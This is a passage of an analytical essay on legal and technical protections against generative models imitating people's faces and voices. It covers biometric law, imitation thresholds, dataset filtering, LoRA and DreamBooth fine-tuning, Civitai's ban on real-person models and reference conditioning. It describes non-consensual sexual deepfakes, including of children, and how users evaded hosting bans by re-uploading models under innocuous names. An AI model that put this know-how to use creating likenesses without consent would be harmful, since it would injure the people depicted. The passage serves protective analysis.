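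The Illinois law's effect on voice models depends largely on what counts as a voiceprint, which the law does not define. *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026), by the plaintiffs' law firm Loevy & Loevy, describes a voiceprint as a mathematical capture of acoustic features such as pitch, timbre and resonance. On that definition, training almost any voice model might involve collecting voiceprints. A narrower definition would include only measurements that can identify the speaker. A federal appeals court took this narrower approach to faces in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), rejecting a claim about face measurements that could not identify anyone.

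The plaintiffs' case is strongest against systems that compute a separate numerical summary of each speaker, because such a summary can often distinguish one person from another. Loevy & Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026) says the voiceprint in that company's cloning products "is the product." The case is weaker against a model that learned from thousands of speakers together and kept nothing separate for each. By early August, Google and Meta had asked judges to dismiss the suits against them, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

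A voice performer living in Illinois could therefore have a good claim against a company that computed such a summary from the two hours of recordings. The private person would probably not have a good claim against the developer of an image generator. The law excludes photographs themselves. Judges have applied it to face measurements that software takes from photographs, but a developer can train on captioned pictures without taking those measurements.

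Few other states let individuals sue over biometric data in this way. Most do recognise some right of publicity, which could serve as a substitute under Schultz's argument that face-recognition software uses a person's image even when no audience sees it. On that view, extracting a faceprint for commercial benefit is itself appropriation, and the same reasoning could cover the numerical summary of a voice.

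## Protecting people at training time

European data protection law and the Illinois biometric law both give some people a way to object before a developer trains on their data. A successful objection makes more difference when the model would otherwise have learned more about the person, and it would learn far more about an actor with 20,000 photographs online than about a private person with 20.

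### How many pictures it takes

The *imitation threshold* is the number of images of a person that a model must be trained on before it can recognisably reproduce that person's likeness. Verma and colleagues estimate that finding it by repeated retraining could cost about $10 million for one person with 100,000 pictures. They instead compared 400 celebrities and 400 politicians.

To count the pictures of each person, they searched the captions for the person's name. On average only 60 per cent of the pictures this found showed the right person, so they used face-recognition software to compare them with up to ten checked photographs of the person and discarded those that didn't match. They then generated 1,000 pictures of each person, with prompts such as "Close-up headshot of [name]", and used a statistical method to find the count at which the average resemblance jumped.

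The revised study, published in December 2025, puts the jump somewhat higher than the first version did, at 234 to 527 pictures. For three versions of Stable Diffusion, the jump came at between 371 and 617 pictures for celebrities and between 284 and 385 for politicians. For an older model with a smaller training set, it came at 626 for celebrities and 449 for politicians. The number may be lower for politicians because they more often appear alone in their pictures.

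This method assumes that if a politician's count rose to 300 pictures, the model would imitate them about as well as it imitates a different politician who already has 300. It also assumes that nothing else associated with fame affects the result and that all pictures contribute about equally. To test these assumptions, Verma and colleagues chose ten politicians who had become well known only after the dataset was compiled. They trained Stable Diffusion further on between 50 and 800 pictures of each, mixed with enough unrelated pictures to make 10,000. Resemblance reached the level typical of successfully imitated politicians at about 250 pictures, close to the comparison method's estimate of 234 for that version of the model.

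The experiment also shows that the threshold is not very sharp. The researchers counted an average resemblance score of 0.26 as imitation, but the score rose gradually, from 0.07 with 50 pictures to 0.16 with 100, 0.21 with 200 and about 0.35 with 700 or 800. Someone with 150 pictures might therefore be partly recognisable, and a statutory threshold of 300 pictures would impose a sharp cutoff on a gradual change.

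Outsiders can't repeat the count for most newer image generators, because the developers don't publish the training data. *NAMESAKES* (2026) offers a partial substitute, which works on newer models such as SDXL and Flux but can't show how many pictures a model needed to learn a face. The researchers generated four faces for each of more than a thousand public figures of varying fame, and used face measurements to estimate whether the model had learned who each name belonged to. If the model hasn't learned a name, it generates an invented face. The test takes between a few seconds and a few minutes per name on a single graphics processor, so a developer or regulator could easily use it to check whether a model can draw somebody.

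*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a technical report on an open image generator, describes a more direct experiment. The developers added photographs of a volunteer the model had never encountered. The volunteer became fully recognisable after about 4,500 exposures with captions in the same language as the test prompts. Each showing of a picture counts as one exposure, including repeats, so the figure isn't comparable with a count of different photographs. With 20 photographs, a developer would have to show the model each one about 225 times, far more than base training on web data normally involves. A private person would be at much greater risk if hundreds of websites copied the photographs, for instance because one became a meme.

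### Memorised photographs

Repetition can also lead a model to memorise a single photograph. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) searched Stable Diffusion for near-copies of training images. They did not count a recognisable picture of Barack Obama, for example, unless it closely matched a training photograph.

"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" tested whether Stable Diffusion reproduces images it was trained on. It used the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images to generate 500 images each, 175 million in total, and looked for captions that repeatedly produced almost the same result. A strict numerical measure confirmed copies of 94 training images, and inspection by eye raised the count to 109. A recognisable person was the main subject of 58 per cent of the copied images. Most of the copied images had at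 least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, though the search had focused on duplicated images.

A model can memorise a picture that isn't duplicated in its training data. Nasr and colleagues also tested Imagen, a larger Google model, and found that it had memorised three of the 500 most unusual pictures in its training data, each of which appeared only once. The same test on Stable Diffusion found none among 10,000. So the private person can't rule out that a model has memorised one of the 20 photographs, but this is very unlikely for any particular photograph.

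Later research gives some reason for more concern. The 2023 method depended on knowing the captions. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, recovered memorised images from an early Stable Diffusion version without captions or access to the training data, so a developer can't rely on keeping either secret to prevent extraction. Many of the recovered images are of kinds that websites repeat often, such as stock photographs, watermarks and room scenes from online shops.

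*Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) is more worrying for people who aren't famous. Given ordinary prompts for products such as T-shirts, with nobody named, Stable Diffusion produced identifiable people from shop pictures. Even when the face was distorted, a tattoo, haircut or pose could identify the person. A user could easily publish such a picture believing the person was invented.

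Some evidence also suggests that exact copying is a limited problem. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) finds that Stable Diffusion produced very close copies of only five of the 61 memorised images it examined. Memorisation in this model mostly meant repeating an image's layout. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) reports that exact copying is much rarer in newer models whose developers removed duplicates before training.

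Removing duplicates is therefore an easy precaution that every developer should take, but it does little to stop a model from imitating the actor, whose 20,000 photographs are mostly different. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) also lists differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can affect the weights and adds random noise to hide its remaining influence. In principle, a developer could apply that limit to all of one person's pictures together. But Nasr and colleagues concluded that the existing techniques reduced quality too much for the privacy they gave.

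### What a developer can leave out

The most drastic option is to remove all pictures of people from the training data. OpenAI did this in 2021 for the public version of GLIDE, one of its early image generators, to make the model less useful to anyone planning to misuse pictures of people. OpenAI also filtered out violent images and some hate symbols, leaving about 67 million captioned pictures out of several hundred million. The public model had less than a tenth as many weights as the full one, so filtering doesn't account for all the difference in quality between them.

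Removing every picture of a person can shrink a training set by more than half. Verma and colleagues found faces in about 57,000 of 100,000 pictures chosen at random from a LAION dataset. A model trained on the rest might be fine for furniture or landscapes but would be useless for film or fashion. Filtering can also do unintended damage. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which Stability AI released in 2024, often drew people lying on grass with mangled limbs, and many users blamed the removal of nude pictures from the training data. But removing everyone is the only filter that also makes reference photographs harder to exploit, because a model trained on very few faces has little general ability to reproduce a new one.

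Blurring faces preserves the rest of each picture. Kaiyu Yang and colleagues blurred the faces in ImageNet, a dataset for training software to recognise objects, and the software's accuracy fell by no more than about one percentage point. That result doesn't carry over to image generators, which would learn to reproduce the blur. A developer would need to add some unblurred faces, perhaps by hiring people to pose. Blurring still has a legal advantage, because the blurring software only has to find faces, not identify them.

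A developer can also keep the faces and delete the names, so the model has much less opportunity to connect them. This takes little effort and should hardly affect ordinary pictures of people. Some developers already replace most captions from the web with descriptions written by another model, as OpenAI did for 95 per cent of the captions it used to train DALL-E 3. These descriptions also protect people if they leave out names. Deleting names mainly affects users who want pictures of historical figures or political satire. It would not prevent the T-shirt problem, where the prompts named nobody.

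Using names to find and delete the actor's pictures is much less reliable. Verma and colleagues searched their 100,000 random pictures for the faces of ten very famous people. The software found 120 faces, nearly half of them Abraham Lincoln's, but only six were in pictures whose captions gave the person's name. The sample is small and the software may have made some false matches, but a search for names could clearly miss a large share of someone's pictures. A picture without the name does little to teach the model whose face it is, so the missed pictures add little to the model's ability to imitate that person. They still matter to somebody who objects to any use of their pictures.

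A developer that trains only on licensed images avoids most of this searching. Adobe trained the first version of its Firefly generator on its own stock library, openly licensed images and works whose copyright had expired. Getty Images left its news and celebrity photographs out of the generator it launched in 2023. Quality may suffer less than one would expect. The research project CommonCanvas trained a generator on about 70 million Creative Commons pictures, roughly 3 per cent of the number in LAION's English-language dataset. Human judges rated the results about as highly as those of Stable Diffusion 2. The model was worse at drawing particular celebrities, though it could still draw some of the most famous.

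A licence to use a picture often comes from the photographer, and the person in the picture may not know the licence exists. Stock agencies usually have a signed release from anyone recognisable in a commercial photograph, but many people signed before image generators existed, expecting to appear in brochures and advertisements.

### What a 95 per cent filter leaves behind

Suppose a developer's filter removes 95 per cent of any person's pictures. It leaves 1,000 of the actor's 20,000 pictures and one of the private person's 20. A thousand is above every threshold for faces, so the model could probably still draw the actor. The private person was already far below every threshold before filtering. The filter therefore probably hasn't changed whether the model can imitate either of them.

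If $N$ is the number of pictures of a person, $T$ is the imitation threshold and $r$ is the share of the pictures that the filter finds, the filter prevents imitation only if

$$N(1-r) < T, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad r > 1-\frac{T}{N}.$$

To keep the actor's pictures down to a threshold of 626, the filter would have to find 96.9 per cent of them. A threshold of 284 would require 98.6 per cent, and a threshold of 50, at which the politicians in the experiment showed hardly any resemblance, would require 99.75 per cent. A 95 per cent filter is most useful to people with a moderate number of pictures. With a threshold of 284, it would protect anyone with between about 300 and 5,700 pictures, who might be a minor actor, a local politician or a private person caught up in a scandal.

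This calculation treats the pictures that the filter misses as a random sample. If they are mostly crowd scenes and faces in profile, the model will learn less from them than from the average picture, which helps the actor. But a filter can also miss a large and consistent group. A filter that searched only for "Thandiwe Newton" would have missed the far more numerous pictures with the spelling "Thandie".

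False matches are also a problem. If face-recognition software wrongly matched one picture in 100,000, a search of LAION-5B for the actor would delete about 58,500 pictures of other people or things, three times as many as it correctly removed. In the worst case, searches for 10,000 people could wrongly delete a tenth of the dataset. People who look like someone on the list would probably lose the most pictures.

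Anyone who thinks that using a person's pictures without permission is wrong in itself will judge the filter more favourably, because it prevented 95 per cent of the unauthorised uses. The thresholds matter only if the aim is to prevent imitation.

A developer can estimate $r$ by asking volunteers to list their pictures online and checking how many the filter finds. After training, it can test whether the model still draws people by name. Outsiders have more difficulty checking whether a particular photograph was in the training data. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) presents a test that only requires querying the model. But two of its test sets consist of pictures that models had apparently memorised, 74 for Stable Diffusion and 10 for Midjourney, and those are probably among the easiest to detect. One of the private person's holiday photographs should be harder to detect because it may have had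 almost no effect on the model.

### Opt-out lists and the need to recognise people

With an opt-out list, a developer uses everyone's pictures except those of people who object. The best-known attempt concerned artworks. In late 2022, Stability AI agreed to respect opt-out requests that the company Spawning was collecting for Stable Diffusion 3, and within months the requests covered about 80 million images. Spawning's system identified images by their web addresses or by the website that hosted them.

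A list of web addresses would work for the private person's 20 photographs if the developer received it before training, but it wouldn't cover copies on other websites. Software can find many of those copies by computing a compact fingerprint of each picture and looking for close matches, without measuring anyone's face. Neither method would find a photograph that a friend took and posted without telling the person.

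To find such a photograph, the developer would have to run face recognition on everyone in the dataset and keep face measurements of the people who had asked to be left alone. The GDPR would probably require explicit consent for such a search. Those who had asked to be left alone could consent for themselves, but not for the strangers whose faces the software would measure to rule them out.

Such a search for the private person's pictures seems likely to do more harm than good, because it would intrude on millions of people to remove pictures that would have taught the model almost nothing about that person. The actor has more to gain, but a search limited to pictures with the actor's name would achieve much of the benefit with far less harm to others. Opt-out lists also help only people who hear about them in time. The actor's agent can keep track of them, but the private person may not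 know that the dataset exists.

### What permission to train must cover

A developer that asks permission first knows whose material it has and doesn't need to search for people who object. But the permission has to be specific. The voice performer might happily let a company use two hours of recordings to improve speech-to-text software, but not to train a model that reads scripts aloud in the performer's voice, because only the second can replace a narrator. The permission should therefore identify the recordings, the company that will train on them, the kind of model and its permitted uses. It should also settle payment and what happens if the performer changes their mind.

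The agreement that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA ratified after its 2023 strike contains a good template for part of this. According to the background paper for the California State Assembly hearing, a studio that wants to use a digital replica generally needs "clear and conspicuous" consent in a separate document, with a "reasonably specific description of the intended use". The separate document helps because a performer signing a long contract can easily overlook one clause about AI. But these terms cover replicas, so they would not stop a studio from training a general model on its old films if the model never imitated an identifiable actor. SAG-AFTRA's 2024 agreement with the voice company Ethovox does cover recordings used to train a general voice model.

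Performers can also negotiate for themselves. Parron Law's *AI Training Data and the Right of Publicity in 2026* (2026), a short note from a firm that sells advice on such contracts, recommends that a training licence specify its scope, its price and a right to withdraw. It also suggests clauses that forbid training altogether. This is sensible advice for someone with bargaining power, but less useful to a freelancer like Linnea Sage, who didn't know that Lovo would clone her voice.

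#### Recording a voice and training on it

In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court considered whether a company that owns recordings of someone may let others train on them. A voice artist named Yin had made recordings for a media company, which owned the copyright. The media company gave them to a software company, which used them to build a text-to-speech voice. Other firms then resold the voice, and Yin discovered it in online videos.

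The court held that copyright in the recordings did not include the right to authorise an AI version of Yin's voice. China's Civil Code protects voices in much the same way as portraits, and the court extended that protection to synthetic voices that listeners can connect with a particular person by timbre, intonation and manner of speaking. It ordered the media company and the software company to pay Yin 250,000 yuan (about $35,000). The firms that had only resold or offered the voice did not have to pay damages because the court found them not at fault.

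In this Beijing ruling, the companies that supplied the recordings and built the voice had to pay, whereas the only defendant in the Berlin decision on the dubbing actor's voice was a customer. The Beijing ruling is a strong precedent for a voice performer suing a studio that sells old recordings to an AI company. But the product imitated one recognisable speaker, so the ruling may not help someone whose recordings a developer mixed with thousands of others to train a model that never sounds like them.

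#### Permission from the person who uploads

Online platforms usually get permission from whoever uploads a video, who may not be the person in it. Since December 2024, YouTube has let creators decide whether outside companies may train on their videos. The setting is off by default, which is better than an opt-out. However, it doesn't stop Google from training its own models on YouTube videos, and it gives no say to people who appear in someone else's video.

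In September 2025, the Bollywood actors Abhishek Bachchan and Aishwarya Rai Bachchan sued Google and other defendants in the Delhi High Court over AI videos that showed them in invented and sometimes sexual scenes. They also objected to YouTube's training policy, which lets uploaders allow other companies to train on their videos. New models may therefore learn from fake videos of the actors and produce more of them. The actors wanted the court to make Google prevent this. The court soon ordered the removal of 518 links, but that order dealt with published material and did not decide whether training on the videos requires the actors' consent.

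Counting pictures would not reveal the harm the Bachchans describe. They appear in so many genuine photographs and films that removing the fakes from training data would hardly affect whether a model can draw them. But removing the fakes might affect what the model associates with their names, especially if a large share of recent videos about them are fake. A platform could reduce the problem by excluding from any training programme the videos it has already taken down or labelled as AI-generated. That would be much easier than asking every uploader to prove that everyone in a video agreed.

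#### Changing one's mind

Withdrawing permission is simple before training, because the developer can delete the files, but deleting them after training doesn't change the model's weights. Withdrawing consent under the GDPR doesn't make the earlier training unlawful, and a company that has spent millions on a model will resist claims that one performer can force it to retrain the model from scratch.

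A more practical option is a contract in which the developer promises to leave the recordings out of its next model, stop offering the performer's voice within a fixed number of days, and keep paying until it retires the current model. With an end date for the model, the performer would also know when the use stops, and the company would know how long it has to earn back its costs. A performer who wants to be able to leave completely should insist that the developer keep their voice in a separate adapter and out of the base model's training data, because deleting an adapter is far easier than removing one voice from weights trained on thousands of people's recordings.

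## Protecting people at fine-tuning time and against reference photographs

Keeping a performer's voice in a separate adapter makes it easy to delete, but a stranger can use the same technique to put anybody's face or voice into a small file and share it. Because the stranger has chosen a specific person, they can hardly claim not to know whose permission to ask for. Fame also matters much less in fine-tuning, because a hobbyist can fine-tune a model on 20 pictures of a private person, far fewer than base training requires.

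### How a model learns one subject

Most personal models use ideas from three methods published in 2021 and 2022. The methods differ mainly in which numbers training changes.

Textual inversion doesn't change the model's weights. An image generator turns each word of a prompt into a list of numbers, and *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022) showed that a user can add an invented word to the model's vocabulary. Training adjusts only the new word's numbers, until prompts containing it produce pictures like the user's example images. The resulting file is only about 30 kilobytes for one version of Stable Diffusion, according to *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (2023). Because the model can only draw what its existing weights allow, it may only approximate a distinctive face.

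Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, retrained the whole model on three to five pictures of one subject. Every picture has the same caption, such as "a [V] dog", where [V] stands for a rare string of characters that means little to the model beforehand. Training on so few pictures can make the model forget what other dogs look like, so that it draws this one whenever somebody asks for a dog. To prevent this, the researchers first had the model generate about 1,000 pictures of "a dog", then trained it on both sets together. In the notation used earlier for diffusion training, the quantity to minimise is roughly

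$$L = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2}_{\text{fit the subject}} + \lambda\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon' - \epsilon_\theta(x'_{t'}, t', c')\rVert^2}_{\text{preserve the class}}$$

Here $x_t$ is a noisy picture of the chosen dog and $c$ is its caption. $x'_{t'}$ is a noisy version of a dog picture the model generated, and its caption $c'$ is "a dog". The number $\lambda$ controls the balance between the two parts and was set to 1.

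The training took about 1,000 steps and five minutes on a data-centre chip. If each step uses one of four pictures, the model is trained on each about 250 times, which is one reason fine-tuning needs so few. The other is that the base model can already generate dogs from different angles and in different light, so it only has to learn what this dog looks like. Ruiz and colleagues tested the method on 21 objects and nine pets, not on people. Human judges preferred it to textual inversion for resemblance to the subject by 68 per cent to 22, with the rest undecided.

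A model fine-tuned in this way takes up more than five gigabytes, which makes it awkward to share. LoRA solved that problem, although *LoRA* (2021) introduced it for language models. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a large table of weights, $W_0$. LoRA leaves that table unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

A table with 768 rows and 768 columns contains 589,824 weights. With a rank of 4, $B$ has 768 rows and 4 columns and $A$ has 4 rows and 768 columns, so training adjusts only 4 × (768 + 768) = 6,144 numbers, one ninety-sixth as many. *BaLoRA* (2026) explains that $B$ starts as all zeros, so the adapter changes nothing until training begins. Hobbyists can combine LoRA and DreamBooth by training a LoRA adapter with DreamBooth-style captions.

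People still use adapters with newer base models, and the requirements for training one remain modest. For Flux, a family of image generators first released in August 2024, Hawkins and colleagues found guidance recommending 20 to 30 pictures, though some of the most popular adapters used about 200. They also found a tutorial that used a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which a keen gamer might own.

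### Who makes personal models, and of whom

Most of what researchers know about personal models comes from Civitai, where uploaders label their own files. Hawkins and colleagues used the label "Celebrity" to count more than 34,000 models, 80 per cent of which were LoRA adapters. They also searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in the name, dropped those with very few downloads, and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. Of these, 2,083 depicted identifiable people. By December 2024, 44 per cent of new Flux adapters on Civitai depicted identifiable people.

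Uploaders' labels are unreliable, but a different method gave a similar total. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) used a separate marker in Civitai's data and found 33,804 adapters of real people, 15 per cent of all adapters on the site. The almost 15 million downloads that Hawkins and colleagues counted are harder to interpret, because someone may download an adapter and never use it, or use it to make thousands of pictures.

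The "Celebrity" label also covers people few would call celebrities, including one who had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, found 16 models of social media creators whose makers openly said they had trained the models on the creators' own posts.

Very little of this activity seems to be done for money. Hawkins and colleagues report that all the "Celebrity" models together received about $1,500 in tips. Civitai also let users offer payment for a model or picture they wanted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025, of which 323 were for real people, 289 of them women. Payments for requests of all kinds averaged five or six dollars. A right that covers only commercial use would therefore not apply to many of the people who make these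 models, though it would apply to the company that hosts them.

### Civitai's ban

For its first two years, Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people on its pages but did not clearly prohibit models that could make them, so an uploader of such a model could obey the rules by choosing innocent sample pictures. In August 2024 the site banned paid requests for depictions of real people, but Ghosh and colleagues found that they continued.

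On 22 May 2025, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) went much further, announcing the removal of every model and image based on a real person, whether famous or private, sexual or not. The ban covered fan art of Indiana Jones, because the character looks like Harrison Ford. Civitai said it needed the change to continue talks with payment companies, and also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. It did not say that hosting the models had been wrong, and it hoped that standards for verifying consent might eventually allow some of them to return.

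Under its ban, Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. But Civitai gave uploaders short notice before removing the models, and users organised to save copies. By July 2025 they had put more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model".

Other studies also found copies of removed models. Wang and colleagues identified 997 models that Civitai had removed but an archive site still offered. Most were probably sexual, and not all depicted real people. Much of the copying began before the May ban. The archive added a very large number of Civitai's models on 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its general content rules. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examined sexual models that users of the anonymous forum 4chan were sharing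 in early 2026. Nearly all the links led to one archive site, and 63 per cent of the models there had disappeared from their original host at least once. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) reports a brief rise in mentions of such models on 4chan in July and August 2025, and suggests that the ban may have pushed people there.

If the 5,000 copies on Hugging Face were most of what survived in public, the ban took about nine tenths of the models out of easy reach, a substantial achievement for one company's policy. The true share is probably lower, because 404 Media could count only the copies it found, and users likely saved the most popular models first. These figures count files or mentions of them, so they don't show whether people made fewer replicas.

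#### Making hosting rules work

The copies survived partly because other hosts had different rules or enforced them less. Hawkins and colleagues read Hugging Face's content policy as prohibiting anything published without the consent of the people it represents. A few months later, 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade models of real people. A rule that readers interpret in opposite ways is unlikely to deter anyone, so a host should say plainly whether it accepts such models and on what conditions.

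Hugging Face also relies heavily on users to report violations, which works badly when nobody can tell what a file does. Wang and colleagues examined 942 Hugging Face collections that the archive linked to, and found that 62 per cent had no description and another 18 per cent had an empty one. They recommend that hosts share digital fingerprints of the models they remove. This would take little effort, and 404 Media used the same kind of fingerprint to find the re-uploaded files. But fingerprints catch only exact copies, because any change to a file changes its fingerprint.

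A host could also run an adapter and look at the pictures, but a plain prompt may reveal nothing, because DreamBooth's second term is meant to keep the model drawing ordinary people when the prompt omits the invented name. About 77 per cent of the models in Wang and colleagues' study came with the words that activate them. For the rest, a host would need a way to discover what the uploader left out, which is the problem *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) addresses.

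A complete ban also has drawbacks, because it excludes people who want a model of themselves, as well as satire. Two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin. But evidence from Civitai suggests that few consenting people lost anything, since only four of the 323 requests for real people came from somebody who claimed to want a model or picture of themselves or their spouse.

### When one photograph is enough

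Reference conditioning copies a person's likeness from a supplied photograph, without an adapter or any training on that person. In one common design, a second network called an encoder turns the photograph into a set of numbers, $r$, which the image generator uses together with the caption, so its noise estimate becomes $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c, r)$. The developer has already trained the system on pictures of many other subjects to produce images that match a reference, so it has learned to copy whatever subject it is given, including people who appear nowhere in its training data.

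*DreamTuner* (2023) could imitate a subject from a single picture, though a little fine-tuning still improved the resemblance. InstantID (early 2024) did the same for faces without fine-tuning. Researchers usually score such systems by using face-recognition software to compare the reference photograph with the generated image. These scores are useful for comparing systems, but they don't measure whether the image would fool the person's friends, who also notice build, posture and expression.

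Resemblance is much less of an obstacle for two common kinds of replica. An editing tool can keep the real face from the photograph and change only the body or clothes. A video generator can use the photograph as its opening frame and animate it, so the face only has to stay convincing for a few seconds.

Cui and colleagues found both kinds in large numbers on 4chan. Over 41 days in early 2026, they collected 24,105 sexual images and videos that they classed as AI-made, on a board where users post a photograph and ask others to alter it. They identified the images with detection software, and included all the videos after finding that over 98 per cent of a random sample of 200 were AI-made. Videos, typically made from one ordinary photograph, were about a third of the total, and photographs altered to remove clothes were another tenth. So at least two fifths of the material probably needed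 no personal model.

The study also found that 56 per cent of the items depicted people who were not celebrities, compared with under 5 per cent in earlier research. Part of that difference comes from where researchers looked. One large marketplace in the earlier studies allowed only celebrities, while 4chan's users could ask for anyone. The software that separated celebrities from others was also only 88 per cent accurate in a test. Still, the finding is strong evidence that private people are now routine targets, which fits the change in the technology, since someone who wants to depict a classmate now needs one photograph instead of 20.

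Reference conditioning bypasses the imitation threshold because the model doesn't have to learn the face. Keeping a private person's pictures out of the training data would therefore not stop a classmate with one photograph from generating their likeness. Rules on fine-tuning don't cover this case either, because there is no adapter for a host to refuse or a court to order deleted.

Adapters still have advantages for someone who wants many pictures of the same person from different angles, or a file to share. On 4chan, the software attributed 36 per cent of the synthetic celebrity images to SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion with many celebrity adapters, but only 18 per cent of the images of other people. The gap was much smaller for videos. Cui and colleagues explain this pattern by the supply of ready-made adapters, which seems plausible. If they are right, rules on adapters mainly help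 people like the actor, while the private person's protection depends more on what happens when somebody uploads a photograph.

### Altering photographs before posting them

One defence people can use themselves is to run photographs through software before posting them. The software makes small changes to the pixels that viewers barely notice but that disrupt a model's training. The best-known version for faces is Anti-DreamBooth, which Van Le, Phung and colleagues presented in 2023. It chooses the changes so that a model fine-tuned on the altered pictures produces poor images of the person.

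These perturbations have not held up well. In 2024, Hönig and colleagues tested Anti-DreamBooth and two similar tools in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, and found that people with little skill could get around all three using widely available techniques. They tested protection of artists' styles rather than faces, so the exact results may not carry over, but there is no obvious reason why faces would be much safer.

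Better perturbations would still have a timing problem. A private person has to choose a perturbation before posting a photograph, and can't later change the copies that other people have saved. Someone who wants to imitate that person can wait for a newer model or a better way around the protection. A perturbation designed to disrupt fine-tuning also may not affect a system that uses the photograph as a reference.

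Coverage is at least as big a problem. The private person might protect all 20 photographs, and then a friend might post an unprotected one from a wedding. One unprotected picture hardly mattered when a model needed 20, but a single clear photograph may be enough for reference conditioning. A social media platform could improve coverage by altering every picture at upload, although everyone who wanted to defeat the protection would then be trying to break the same method.

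Perturbations take little effort to apply and may deter someone who isn't very determined, so there is no harm in using them if the person understands how weak they are. The danger is that people who overestimate the protection will post pictures they would otherwise have kept private. Because the protection is weak, developers and legislators shouldn't treat these tools as a substitute for asking permission.

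### Checking uploaded photographs

A company that runs an image service receives the reference photograph before generating anything, so it can check each one in a way that someone compiling a dataset of billions of pictures can't. There are several ways to do this, and their effects on privacy differ greatly.

The least intrusive check determines only whether the photograph shows a real person. If it does, the service refuses to undress them or put them in a sexual scene. This protects private people as well as actors, and the company doesn't have to identify anyone or keep a list of faces. The service will sometimes refuse people who want sexual pictures of themselves, but that seems a minor drawback.

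A service could also compare each face with a list of people who have asked for protection. This suits actors, whose agents can supply pictures and keep the list current. It works less well for private people, who would have to give their face measurements to every service that somebody might misuse. The service would also have to measure everyone else's face in uploaded photographs, which in Europe would raise the same explicit-consent problem as searching a training set.

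The strictest option is to require proof that the user is the person in the photograph. Requiring this for every edit would stop people from brightening a family portrait or removing a stranger from a holiday picture. It makes more sense for requests to create a realistic new scene or make someone appear to speak.

Scale is a good reason for companies to do at least the first check, because changing one system can prevent a lot of harm. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that xAI's chatbot, Grok, generated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

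But companies don't see what people do on their home computers. In the 4chan study, the software attributed about 74 per cent of the videos to Wan and Hunyuan, two families of video models with publicly available weights. Users also got round the restrictions on general-purpose services, though the researchers saw only a few cases of this. Upload checks can therefore stop many casual users, but they will do little to stop an experienced hobbyist who takes requests from others.

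### Proof of consent

The obvious rule for adapters and voice clones is that nobody should build one without the person's permission. Some hosting sites already have a consent rule similar to the one Hawkins and colleagues propose. For example, 3DExport's *Real Person Likeness, Deepfake, and AI-Generated Content Policy* requires "prior explicit written consent" from anyone whose face, body or voice a user's upload depicts.

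Written consent protects people only as well as it is verified. When Civitai's users questioned one request for pictures of a woman, the requester replied that she was his wife. Ghosh and colleagues point out that nobody could verify this, and that even if it was true, the woman had no way to confirm or refuse. Voice services have had the same weakness. In 2025 the American organisation Consumer Reports tried six voice-cloning products, and four required little more than a declaration that the user had the right to clone the voice. Lovo, the company that Lehrman and Sage sued, was one of the four.

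A better check involves the person directly. A voice service can show the speaker a random sentence to read aloud within a short time, then compare the reading with the recordings. A service that trains face adapters can ask for a short live video and compare it with the training pictures. Someone with two hours of the voice performer's recordings, or 20 photographs of the private person, would then need that person to take part. Services would have to keep improving these checks, because convincing live fakes are a growing threat to them.

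The comparison uses biometric data, but the person is present and can agree to it. If the check fails, the uploaded photographs probably show somebody else, who has not agreed to anything. The service should delete those photographs and measurements promptly, unless it needs them to report a crime.

The best place for this check is where the training happens. Companies that rent out computing power for fine-tuning can see that a customer has uploaded 20 pictures of the same face, whereas a model-hosting site may receive only a finished file called "Test model". Wang and colleagues recommend that such companies examine both the training data and the resulting model before release. A service can also keep a personal model on its own computers and let only the person's chosen users run it. If the person later withdraws permission, the service can delete the model without tracking down downloaded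 copies.

Consent to a personal model should be as specific as permission to train a base model. An identity check shows only that the person agreed to something, so the service still has to record which uses they allowed, such as one film but no advertisements, and limit the model to those uses.

#### People who have lost their voice

A ban on personal models would hurt people who depend on them. People who gradually lose their speech to illness can use a synthetic copy of their voice to keep speaking through a computer. When Apple introduced its Personal Voice feature in 2023, users read randomly chosen phrases aloud for about 15 minutes, and the phone built the voice itself. The random phrases amount to a consent check, because they make it hard to use someone else's old recordings.

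A voice-cloning service that requires a freshly spoken sentence would turn away people who can no longer speak clearly. In 2024 OpenAI described a young patient who had lost fluent speech because of a brain tumour. Doctors recreated her voice from a video she had recorded for a school project, using the company's Voice Engine, which needs only about 15 seconds of audio.

Such a service needs another way to establish consent, for example a live video in which the person types or nods their answer, with a doctor or speech therapist confirming who they are. Relatives can help find old recordings, but their word alone should not be enough while the patient can still communicate, because a relative may be the person who wants to misuse the voice. This takes more work than an automatic test, but a company that offers voice cloning to the public can reasonably do this extra work, since these applicants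 will be far fewer than ordinary customers.

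## Removing a person from a trained model

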